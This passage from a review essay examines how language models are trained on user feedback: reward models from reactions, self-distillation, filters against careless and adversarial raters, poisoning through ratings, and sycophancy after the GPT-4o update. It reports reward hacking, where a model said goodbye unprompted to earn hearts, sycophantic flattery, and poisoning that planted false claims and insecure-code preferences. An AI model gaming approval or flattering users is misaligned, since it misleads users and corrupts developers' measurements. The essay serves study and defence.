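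Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama 3.1. Their 20,000 prompts came from a curated instruction dataset, so users' reactions shaped the judgments but users didn't write the prompts, which is nearly the reverse of InstructGPT's arrangement. During training, Llama wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the answers WildReward scored highest and lowest became a pair for DPO. Llama's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. With ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, the same procedure raised it to 60.4.

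Part of that 2.2-point advantage may come from WildReward's newer underlying model, but how the answers were produced mattered more. When Llama wrote all the answers before training began, WildReward raised the average only to 58.6, possibly because the saved answers became less relevant as the model changed. The largest gains were on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, which use language models as judges. The gain on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, was less than a point.

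### Self-distillation from follow-up messages

RLHI and WildReward both need a language model to find the feedback before training can start, and this detection has proved unreliable. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this step. A chatbot that sees a user's complaint can often already tell what it should have written, so the method trains it to write that way without seeing the complaint.

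Call the conversation so far x, the model's answer y, and the user's next message o. The method runs the same model twice over the answer it has already given. The first pass uses only x. The second adds o to the prompt, with an instruction to use this future message as a guide. For each token yᵢ, the method compares the two probabilities:

Aᵢ = log( P(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / P(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) )

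A positive value means that the token looks better in hindsight, and training makes it more likely. A negative value means that it looks worse, and training makes it less likely. Averaged over the model's own answers, these adjustments reduce the following loss:

L = Σᵢ KL( P(· | x, earlier tokens) ‖ P(· | x, o, earlier tokens) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. Training changes only the first set, with the second as a fixed target. Teaching one model to match another's probabilities is called distillation. Here both sets come from the same model, so the method is called self-distillation.

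In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requires the answer to be YES or NO. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." If the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 0.80, and this rises to 0.90 when it can see the objection, then A is log(0.90 / 0.80), or about +0.12, so training slightly reinforces the word.

Suppose the comma's probability was originally 0.60 but is 0.05 in hindsight, because the user's objection shows that the answer should have ended before it. A is then log(0.05 / 0.60), or about −2.5, so training strongly discourages the comma and makes the alternatives more likely, mainly ending the answer. The next time someone asks for a one-word answer, the model is more likely to give one without needing an objection first. The Cringe loss would have discouraged "YES" along with the rest of the reply.

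The method should also work when a message contains no feedback. If a user asks for an email and then asks for 27 × 4, the second request doesn't help judge the email. The two sets of probabilities are then nearly the same, so A is close to zero and the model hardly changes. Kleine Buening and colleagues found this pattern in their examples of unrelated messages, but these illustrations don't establish how often a model mistakenly treats an ordinary change of subject as feedback in a large log.

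For the main experiment, the researchers used 14,000 conversations from a part of WildChat that others had selected for signs of feedback. These gave about 50,000 combinations of conversation, answer and next message. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the models in training were learning from other models' mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the method only an approximation of the version described above.

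Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, improved on all five main tests. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required format. Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2.0, from 37.9 to 46.1, but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding questions. Two versions of Olmo 3 gained 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. The version that gained 1.4 points also gained 1.8 points on creative writing. All other Olmo 3 scores rose by less than half a point or did not rise.

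Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers halved its AlpacaEval 2.0 score, to 18.9, so these gains didn't come from copying those answers. The amount of feedback in the data also seems to matter. When trained on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B scored 50.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0 instead of 51.9, and did slightly worse than the original model on difficult mathematics and coding.

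The method can also adapt a model to one person, but the evidence for this comes from simulated users. In one test, a language model played someone who liked brief, casual summaries. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the adapted model's summaries more than 85 percent of the time. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. Real people are less consistent than this simulated user. Kleine Buening and colleagues also note that the method can't distinguish a well-meant request from an attempt to make the model misbehave.

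### Gains in live products

All three frozen-log projects are limited because nobody used the trained models for their own purposes. The reported gains are mostly in ratings by other language models. A live product can test a model more directly, although the results depend on how the company makes the comparison.

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model for CodeBuddy, Tencent's programming assistant. The model suggests code at the programmer's cursor, and the programmer accepts, edits or ignores it. *Echo* treats whatever code the programmer leaves there as the answer the model should have given. Programmers need their code to work, so they correct bad suggestions without being asked for feedback.

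To find the final code, the system records the text before and after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. It tracks the gap between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, then extracts the text that fills it. This text is often much longer than a suggestion should be, so a larger language model cuts it to the next logical unit, such as a line or a function call. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords and cases where the programmer's action is hard to interpret.

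The researchers also adjusted the mixture of examples. They included some empty ones because sometimes the model should suggest nothing, but too many made it suggest code too rarely. With 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten others worked best. The model learned to predict the final code from the text on either side. As in LIGHT, users had written the examples to imitate, which is possible here because the programmer and the model are both writing the same code.

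Over five months, the share of the tool's suggestions that Tencent Cloud's programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. More than 10,000 people used the tool each day. When Dong and colleagues deployed the model to customers outside the company, the acceptance rate was 37.55 percent, compared with 25.01 percent for a model trained on conventional data. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to the programmers who had supplied the examples.

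Acceptance rates reflect real users' decisions about their own work, which makes them more relevant than benchmark scores. But the internal figures compare successive months, so changes in the product, its users or their projects could have contributed. The acceptance rate can also rise because a model makes fewer suggestions in difficult places. The share of all code that came from the model rose from 35.2 to 38.3 percent inside the company. That is an increase of about 9 percent, compared with 39 percent for the acceptance rate, so the tool's contribution to programmers' work grew much less than the acceptance rate suggests. A programmer may also leave a quick workaround in place, and Echo would treat it as correct.

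*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a randomised test, which avoids the problem of comparing different months. Users of a live product talked to one of three versions of a model, with at least a million prompts for each version. The researchers had built a reward model to predict whether a user would leave a "Love" reaction, and they trained the three versions with zero, moderate and heavy weight on this prediction. Love reactions were 9.7 percent more frequent with moderate weight than with zero weight, and 28 percent more frequent with heavy weight.

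The test shows that training on users' approval can increase approval from real users. The researchers found that the training mainly changed the model's personality. They also found signs of reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The version with the largest gain in Love reactions had started ending conversations unnecessarily.

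## Careless and adversarial users

The fifth premise is that developers can filter out careless and adversarial feedback. Unpleasant users are easily confused with unreliable ones. Someone who insults a chatbot all afternoon may still rate its replies honestly. The insults are poor examples to imitate, but the ratings are usable, and the conversation covers situations in which the chatbot needs practice. Another user may write polite messages and deliberately give the worst replies a thumbs-up, so that the messages may be fine but the ratings are harmful. A filter that looks only for rude messages would discard the first user's honest ratings and keep the second user's false ones.

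Careless users add errors without meaning to, for example by pressing the wrong button or rating an answer they haven't read. Suppose good answers get higher ratings than bad ones by some average gap, and a share e of all ratings is then reversed at random. The gap in the recorded ratings shrinks:

recorded gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If a fraction e of ratings are wrong, a developer needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many ratings to measure the smaller gap equally well. That is about 1.6 times as many if 10 percent are wrong, and 25 times as many if 40 percent are. At 50 percent the gap disappears, and beyond that it reverses. Users who press buttons at random get about half their ratings right, so they can hide the gap. Only users who systematically give the wrong rating, usually on purpose, can reverse it.

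### Microsoft's Tay

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Microsoft told visitors to Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within a day, Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

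eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse the "commenting skills" of its chatbot, Tay. The statement doesn't establish that Microsoft had retrained Tay on those users' messages. People can get a chatbot to repeat offensive text within one conversation, without any training, and eWeek describes Tay as "parroting" its users at first. Tay is therefore good evidence that a public chatbot can attract organised abuse, but weak evidence about what happens when a developer trains on feedback.

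### Hostile conversations with BlenderBot 3

BlenderBot 3 provides better evidence because Meta recorded both the abuse and the ratings. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if the website's safety classifier had flagged more than 5 percent of its messages. This applied to 60,128 conversations, or 26 percent of those they analysed. They estimate that around 30 percent of participants behaved adversarially. They call the cut-off relatively arbitrary, and it is low enough that one flagged message makes a conversation of fewer than 20 messages adversarial.

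The split still separates two noticeably different groups. Crowdworkers judged 23 percent of users' messages inappropriate in the adversarial conversations and 5 percent in the others, though the ratings differ much less. The table repeats the earlier calculation of how each reaction changes the odds that a message is good, separately for each group.

| User's reaction | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
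|---|---|---|
| Like | multiplied by 1.9 | multiplied by 1.25 |
| Dislike: off topic | divided by 9.3 | divided by 6.1 |
| Dislike: nonsensical | divided by 4.9 | divided by 3.6 |
| Dislike: inappropriate | divided by 7.5 | divided by 3.4 |
| Dislike: other | divided by 2.4 | divided by 1.8 |

Every reaction is weaker evidence in adversarial conversations, but none reverses its meaning, as would happen if most of these users were lying. Likes weaken the most, along with complaints about inappropriate messages. A person trying to get an insult out of a chatbot may well give it a thumbs-up for producing one. Complaints that a reply was off topic remain quite informative, perhaps because even a hostile user wants the chatbot to respond to the provocation.

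About a fifth of all reactions came from adversarial conversations. A developer who discarded them all would lose many honest ratings, particularly on the hostile exchanges where a chatbot is most likely to go wrong.

### The SafetyMix benchmark

Real ratings don't come with a record of who lied, so it is hard to test a filter on them. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, simulated the users instead. They took 30,000 messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled, about a tenth of them unsafe. For half of the messages, the crowdworkers had tried to write something that would be difficult for a classifier, such as an insult without swear words. The researchers assigned about ten messages to each simulated user and corrupted some users' labels in a controlled way. They call the resulting benchmark SafetyMix.

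The researchers trained a classifier on the users' labels and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. Each experiment used only 200 training messages, from roughly 20 users, because the task would have been too easy with more. The researchers used another 24 messages to decide when to stop training.

Reliable users are "helpers" in the paper and all others are "trolls", including careless ones. A label-transition matrix describes each type by giving the probability of each label for truly safe and truly unsafe messages. For a user who reverses 80 percent of labels, it is:

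| | Message is safe | Message is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **User marks it safe** | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **User marks it unsafe** | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A helper's matrix has 1 in the top left and bottom right and 0 elsewhere. If half the users are helpers and half reverse 80 percent of their labels, the average of the two matrices has 0.6 where the labels are right and 0.4 where they are wrong. A crowd in which everyone carelessly reversed 40 percent of labels would have the same average, so a developer who looks only at the pooled labels can't tell the two populations apart. In the first population, though, the mistakes are concentrated in one half of the users, and a filter can use this if each label is linked to the user who supplied it.

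### Filtering by message and by user

The simplest filter evaluates each message separately. It splits the data into several parts and predicts the labels in each part using a classifier trained on the others. It then removes every message whose predicted label differs from the user's label, and trains a final classifier on the rest. This can work even with badly corrupted data, because a classifier trained on labels that are 60 percent correct will usually be somewhat more accurate than the labels themselves.

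A second filter counts how often the predictions disagree with each user and removes all messages from users above a threshold. A combined filter removes the worst users entirely and then removes individual suspicious messages from everyone else.

The gentlest version gives each message a soft score. Let f be the probability that the classifier assigns to the label the user chose. The score is

score = α × f(this message) + (1 − α) × average f of the same user's other messages

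where the researchers choose the weight α. Suppose a user marks a message safe and the classifier gives a 60 percent chance that it is safe, so f is 0.6. With a weight of 0.5, the message scores 0.45 if the user's other messages average 0.3, but 0.75 if they average 0.9. A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would remove the message in the first case and keep it in the second, although the message and label are identical.

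The table shows the final classifier's error rate (%) when half of the users were unreliable in the way described. The error rate is the average of the rates for safe and unsafe messages, so guessing gives 50. "Perfect removal" uses the researchers' knowledge of which data the trolls corrupted.

| Unreliable half of the users | No filter | By message | By user | Combined | Soft score | Perfect removal |
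|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all helpers) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Reverse 80% of labels | 31 | 19 | 23 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Reverse 80% of labels, on difficult messages | 29 | 18 | 23 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| Choose 80% of labels at random | 16 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Mark everything safe | 21 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 17 | 6 |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22 | 21 | 21 | 10 | 21 | 5 |
| Write only difficult unsafe messages and mark them safe | 21 | 31 | 38 | 28 | 30 | 5 |

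When half the users reversed 80 percent of their labels, the combined filter cut the error rate from 31 to 12 percent. Perfect removal would have cut it to 8 percent, which is still higher than the 4 percent in the all-helper experiment because less data remains. The combined filter was also best or tied for best for every other type of user except the last.

Ju and colleagues conclude that methods based on users work best. In their results, knowing the user helped when the filter combined this with a judgment of each message. Removing users entirely was never better than removing individual messages, and was worse in several cases. The researchers explain that it throws away the good labels of people who lie only part of the time.

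They also tried reversing suspicious labels instead of removing them. This gave an error rate of 23 percent in the main experiment, compared with 19 percent for removal. A mistaken reversal adds a false label to the data instead of just losing an honest one. Another method, soft bootstrapping, had an error rate of 24 percent. It kept all the messages but trained the classifier towards a blend of the user's label and the classifier's own current prediction.

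In the all-helper experiment, where every user was honest, most filters raised the error rate by a point or two because they removed correct labels. The soft score avoided this increase. Differences this small don't mean much, however, since the figures are averages of five or ten runs on very small datasets.

### Why the filters failed on one type of troll

The last row of the table, for users the paper calls "gaslight trolls", is the most worrying. They write only unsafe messages with no obvious signs of being unsafe, and mark them all as safe. Four of the filters in the table made the classifier worse than using no filter, and soft bootstrapping only matched the unfiltered 21 percent.

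The filters depend on honest labels outnumbering false ones for each kind of message, but here most unsafe messages have false labels. If the helpers and the trolls each wrote 100 messages, and a tenth of the helpers' messages and all of the trolls' were unsafe, the data would contain 10 unsafe messages with the right label and 100 with the wrong one. A classifier trained on this mixture learns to label most unsafe text as safe. Its predictions will then tend to contradict the helpers' unsafe labels, so the filter removes some of the few labels that could have corrected it. Ju and colleagues make the related point that the data contained no correctly labelled examples of the difficult unsafe messages.

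They consider this realistic. An organised group could also create it fairly easily, since it only needs to outnumber the honest users who write about the same subject.

### How many ratings a filter needs from each user

Suppose a classifier disagrees with 20 percent of an honest user's labels and 80 percent of a liar's. A filter removes any user whose labels the classifier disagrees with more than half the time. With ten labels per user, the filter would wrongly remove about 0.6 percent of honest users and miss about 3 percent of liars. With three labels per user, both error rates would be 10 percent.

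SafetyMix has about ten labels per user. BlenderBot 3's users seldom left that many reactions, averaging only two or three even in conversations that contained any. A developer can combine a person's reactions across conversations only if the person signs in or the developer can recognise them in some other way. Xu and colleagues filtered this feedback for BlenderBot 3x by removing some users entirely, the approach that had done relatively badly on SafetyMix, and the reward model's accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

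Ju and colleagues also tested the soft score on 527 messages that members of the public sent to BlenderBot 3 in 81 conversations. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response, and the task was to find the bad ones using scores from an existing safety classifier. At various weights, taking the user's other messages into account gave higher precision at the same recall than judging each message alone.

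This shows that bad behaviour tends to come from the same people, but it isn't a test of false feedback, because the users hadn't labelled these messages. The test also defined bad behaviour broadly. In a larger sample from the same deployment, only 42 percent of the users' messages that crowdworkers considered poor were rude or inappropriate, so many of the "trolls" in the test may only have changed the subject.

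### Honest minorities

All these filters treat disagreement with a prediction as a sign of unreliability, and the prediction reflects what most users say. Suppose 1,000 people honestly rate the same kind of joke. Nine hundred find it harmless, and the 100 whom it mocks find it offensive. A classifier trained on these ratings will predict "harmless", so a filter that works message by message will remove the 100 dissenting ratings and leave data in which nobody finds the joke offensive.

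Annotators who disagree with the majority may also be better informed. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) argues that the majority's label may be the wrong one to use when members of the group a statement targets disagree with it. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) trained a model to predict each annotator's labels separately and warned that developers could misuse such a model to identify frequent dissenters and exclude their views.

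*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) measured how often filters make this mistake. The researchers found only two public datasets that still included answers from annotators whom earlier quality checks had identified as spammers. In one, 19 of the 123 people who rated the harmfulness of 350 items were spammers. In the other, 40 of the 207 workers who answered questions about their experience of online work were spammers. The researchers scored the annotators with three standard methods, all based on the pattern of a person's answers, and removed the lowest scorers.

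Results were best when the filters removed fewer than 5 percent of annotators, although 15 and 19 percent were spammers. When the filters removed more, they increasingly removed people who disagreed, and the average answers moved away from those of the genuine annotators. On the survey, assuming that everyone was genuine classified people at least as accurately as any level of filtering.

The filters did badly partly because they looked for the wrong behaviour. Most spammers' answers were about as varied as other people's, and the minority who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always picks the most common answer will agree with the majority quite often, and can look more reliable than an honest person with unusual opinions. These spammers were paid annotators, who have a reason to finish quickly. Careless users have different motives, but a user who presses thumbs-up on everything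 would be just as hard to detect by comparing their answers with other people's.

Dissent differs from spam in that people in a minority tend to disagree with the majority on particular subjects and to agree with one another, whereas random answers show neither pattern. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that uses this difference to estimate a separate correct label for each subpopulation. In simulations, the model recovered the minority's label even when the minority had supplied a quarter as much data as the majority, and it still estimated the majority's label well. However, it needs several people from the minority to judge the same item, and a chatbot's reply usually has only one reader.

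### Testing attention without judging the answers

Companies can check paid annotators by slipping in questions with known answers or by asking the same question twice. They can't easily do this to users, who choose their own questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest a way to measure attention during ordinary use. Some chatbots occasionally show users two answers and ask which is better. If a stronger model writes one and a weaker model the other, attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than not, while careless users will choose each about equally often.

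Let μ be the share of comparisons in which the stronger model's answer is better, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 (random choices) to 1 (full attention). Then

P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 70 percent of the time, a half-attentive user 60 percent, and a careless one 50 percent. Over 50 comparisons, the attentive user should choose the stronger model about 35 times and the careless one about 25 times, which is enough of a difference to tell most attentive users from careless ones. Over ten comparisons, the expected counts are 7 and 5, and chance can easily reverse the order.

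The formula alone also can't distinguish inattentive users from models that are close in quality. A 60 percent preference for the stronger model could come from fully attentive users with μ at 0.6, or from largely inattentive ones with μ at 1. Cai and Li mostly assume the developer knows μ, and suggest estimating it by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen comparisons. The method therefore still needs some annotators, but far fewer than labelling everything would.

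Cai and Li report that filtering by attentiveness improved later training. The filter doesn't test whether a user agrees with others about any particular answer, so it is less likely to remove someone for one unusual opinion. It could still remove a person who consistently prefers the weaker model, perhaps because its answers are shorter. The formula also can't represent a user who deliberately picks the worse answer every time, because the lowest possible attentiveness corresponds to random choices. When μ is 0.7, such a user would choose the stronger model only 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random choices.

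### Poisoning by users who follow the rules

Adversarial users can also have a specific aim, such as making a model repeat a false claim. Planting training examples to change a model's behaviour is called data poisoning. Chatbot users can attempt it without breaking into any system, because they write prompts and rate replies as part of normal use.

The scarcity of ratings makes this easier. BlenderBot 3's users rated about 4.5 percent of its messages, so a person who rates every message has as much influence as about 22 ordinary users who chat for the same length of time. If 1 percent of users did this and the rest rated 4.5 percent of messages, the 1 percent would supply

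0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.045) ≈ 18 percent

of all ratings.

Rando and Tramèr (2023) showed that people who falsify preference labels in a training set can plant a hidden weakness in the resulting model, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) leaves defences against such poisoning largely to future work. This attack requires access to the annotators' data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025) studied what an ordinary user could do by writing prompts and pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without being able to write the model's replies or alter the training data directly.

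This restriction had seemed reassuring, since users can reward only what a model already produces. Developers might also expect thousands of honest ratings to outweigh a few false ones, and training on ratings to change a model's tone more than its knowledge. The researchers tested these assumptions by using KTO to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of poisoned and ordinary ratings. They then measured whether the model assigned a higher probability to a true answer or a false one.

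In the first experiment, the false claims were about an invented animal, and the poisoned ratings made up 10 percent of 2,000 training examples. The model preferred the false answer about 5 percent of the time before training, 51 percent after the simpler attack, and 65 percent after a stronger one. An attacker with direct access to the training data could raise this to 97 percent.

A second experiment used fake financial news about real organisations. With 2,000 ordinary ratings and no poisoned ones, the model preferred the false headlines 27 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 poisoned ratings raised this to 85 percent. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised it from 32 to 73 percent, so five times as much ordinary data weakened the attack but did not stop it. In a third experiment, where poisoned ratings made up 40 percent of the data, the model preferred code with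 a security flaw 53 percent of the time, compared with at most 3 percent before.

The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed in any of these experiments. A developer who checked a new version only on standard benchmarks would probably not notice that anything was wrong.

The results show that the attack is possible, but they don't establish how dangerous it would be to a large product. Even in the test with the most ordinary data, poisoned ratings made up 9 percent of the total. A thousand of them would have been about 1 percent of BlenderBot 3's feedback and a far smaller share of a popular assistant's. The ordinary ratings also came from a dataset that Zephyr had already been trained on, which the researchers chose so that it would have little effect on the model. Fresh ratings from real users might counteract the poison better, especially if some concerned the same subject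 as the poisoned ones.

Choosing between two prepared answers is also an easier test of the attack than free conversation. In the revised paper, Hilel and colleagues added open-ended questions and used another language model to check the answers for the false claims. The effect on these questions was weak. They acknowledge that commercial developers may already have filters that stop such attacks. They contacted major developers before publishing and advise caution about training on unfiltered feedback, but they don't propose or test a particular defence.

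### Defences against poisoning

The filters from SafetyMix would catch a clumsy poisoner, but a patient one could get past them. Suppose someone gives mostly honest ratings, so that their average f is 0.9, and occasionally a false one with an f of 0.2. With a weight of 0.5, the false rating scores 0.55 and survives a cut-off of 0.5. Giving users credit for past honesty protects sincere people with unusual opinions, but it also lets careful liars through.

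A service can limit how much each account contributes without judging who is honest. In the example above, where 1 percent of users supplied 18 percent of the ratings, counting ratings on at most a tenth of each user's messages would reduce that group's share to about 2 percent. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) recommends a similar limit for websites where the public votes on chatbots, along with a search for accounts whose votes are statistically unusual. An attacker can respond by opening more accounts, so the limit helps most where accounts are hard or expensive to create, and does little for a service that anyone can use without signing in.

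Detecting unusual votes has only partly worked. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested defences on a site that ranks chatbots by public votes. A statistical test caught some kinds of rigging, but others looked much like normal voting. Filtering votes reduced the manipulation, but the rigged model still rose more than six places. Votes on a ranking are easier to check than ratings of a chatbot because many people compare the same models.

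Several recent methods change the training instead. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability during training and gives less weight to those whose labels keep conflicting with what the model has learned. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a table of error rates for each annotator, much like the label-transition matrix in SafetyMix, and assumes that every comparison has one true answer. That assumption is reasonable for arithmetic, but for jokes it again treats honest disagreement as error.

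*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attaches a reliability weight w to every comparison. Let m be how strongly the model being trained agrees with the reported preference, from −1 to 1. The method models the probability of that report as

r = 1/2 + (w − 1/2) × m

and training tries to make r high. If m is 0.6 and w is 1, r is 0.8, and the model learns from the label as usual. If w is 0.5, r is 0.5 whatever the model does, so the label has no effect. If w is 0, r is 0.2, and the model can raise it only by moving towards the opposite preference. This is an efficient way to use a consistent liar, whose ratings are informative once reversed. But if the method mistakes an honest dissenter for a liar, it doesn't just ignore that person's view. It trains the model to oppose it.

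A developer can also rely less on users' ratings. For tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics, the program can supply the reward. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this leaves no outside preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. Users can still contribute the questions. However, the approach doesn't work for summaries, advice and conversation, where developers most want people's judgments.

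*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot system whose developers predict which answers users will give a thumbs-up. They use these predictions, alongside a separate reward model, to choose among candidate answers for training, but they don't let reinforcement learning maximise the predictions directly. This limits the effect of false ratings, though the developers did it because of reward hacking, including a tendency to favour flattery that sincere users had rewarded.

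## Sincere approval of bad answers

The sixth premise is that users' approval still identifies good answers after developers have trained a model to earn it. This can fail even when every user is attentive and honest, because a person can sincerely like a pleasant answer that is wrong. A model that learns from such ratings will produce more answers like it. On BlenderBot 3, a like multiplied the odds that a message was good by about 1.8, but that figure comes from a chatbot that nobody had yet trained to get likes.

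### Approval, engagement and benefit

Approval is a favourable judgment a user gives at the time, such as a thumbs-up or a thank-you. Engagement is how much a person uses the product, including how long a conversation lasts and whether they come back. Benefit is whether the answer leaves the person better off, by standards they would accept once they knew how things turned out. A developer can record approval and engagement, but benefit often appears later and outside the product.

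Approval, engagement and benefit don't always go together. Someone who thanks a chatbot for a train time and leaves approves of the answer but engages only briefly, while someone who spends an hour arguing with a chatbot that has insulted them is engaged but disapproving. A person who asks for advice before every small decision uses the chatbot often with little benefit, whereas a clear answer can help a user by making further questions unnecessary. A user may also dislike hearing that a business plan will lose money, even though the warning is useful, or be delighted with an angry message to a former partner and regret sending it.

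Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) document regret of this kind in *Who's in Charge?*, which used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. Many soon wished they hadn't, and some wrote "It wasn't me".

The researchers also found that, in the feedback users submitted, conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions had a higher rate of thumbs-up than the baseline. The severe cases were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They were also concentrated in subjects such as relationships and health. People may be more generous with praise on those subjects, as they seemed to be in ChatGPT conversations about feelings, so the comparison doesn't prove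 that users approved because of the distortion. The researchers say only that short-term preferences and long-term interests may conflict, and that some people may want to defer to an assistant.

### How training can break a useful signal

A simple model shows why a reliable signal can fail under training. Suppose that

approval = quality + charm

and that in a chatbot's existing answers, quality varies a lot (a standard deviation of 1) while charm varies little (0.2) and independently. Approval then has a correlation of 0.98 with quality, and a developer would reasonably conclude that it is an excellent measure.

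Training changes whichever part is easier to change. If it raises charm by 1.5 and lowers quality by 0.3, approval rises by 1.2 while the answers get worse. This problem didn't show up in the original data because none of the answers in it were nearly as charming. These numbers are invented, but Meta's researchers found a similar pattern in a live product.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, training on predicted "Love" reactions, or hearts, made hearts up to 28 percent more frequent. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. The researchers also tested their reward model on ten versions of the Meta AI chatbot that had not been directly trained to get hearts. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts when real users tried each version.

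Training the chatbot to raise those scores made it less helpful, as measured by a separate reward model trained on expert annotations. The chatbot's average helpfulness score fell by 4 percent with a moderate weight on Love (0.1) and by 16 percent with a heavy one (0.3). The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 throughout. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness as maintained, which is hard to reconcile with the larger fall.

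The 9.7 percent gain in hearts from the moderate weight is also uncertain. Users leave a heart on about one message in a thousand, so a million prompts yield only about a thousand hearts. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain is about 1 to 19 percent with the moderate weight and 19 to 37 percent with the heavy one.

The reward hacking arose because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to receive one. A goodbye had been a sign that a conversation had gone well, but the model could say it regardless. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 percent with the moderate weight and 2.8 percent with the heavy one. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the heavily weighted version said goodbye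 each time.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model also gave lower scores to proper refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to preserve those refusals.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered this problem publicly with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

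OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday OpenAI began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to improve the use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". Since OpenAI published no weights or measurements,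 outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

An invented example shows how such a shift could happen. A user makes a false claim, and the model can either correct it or agree. The correction scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs. Agreement scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on thumbs, then

total reward = primary reward + w × thumbs

| Weight on thumbs (w) | Correction | Agreement |
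|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.14 |

Training favours the correction when w is below 0.4 and agreement when it is above. Agreement can also come out ahead at a lower weight if other changes in the same update weaken the primary reward. At a weight of 0.3, the correction normally scores 0.92 and agreement 0.87, but if the primary reward falls to 70 percent of its former strength, the correction scores 0.68 and agreement 0.69. A developer who tested the changes one at a time could find each of them harmless, which fits OpenAI's remark that its changes had looked beneficial individually.

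Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

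The A/B tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which measure approval or engagement. A model trained partly to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, so the favourable result was weak evidence that the update was good for users. Still, user feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored in the days before the rollback. Reactions from a wider public can help expose a fault even when ratings contributed to it.

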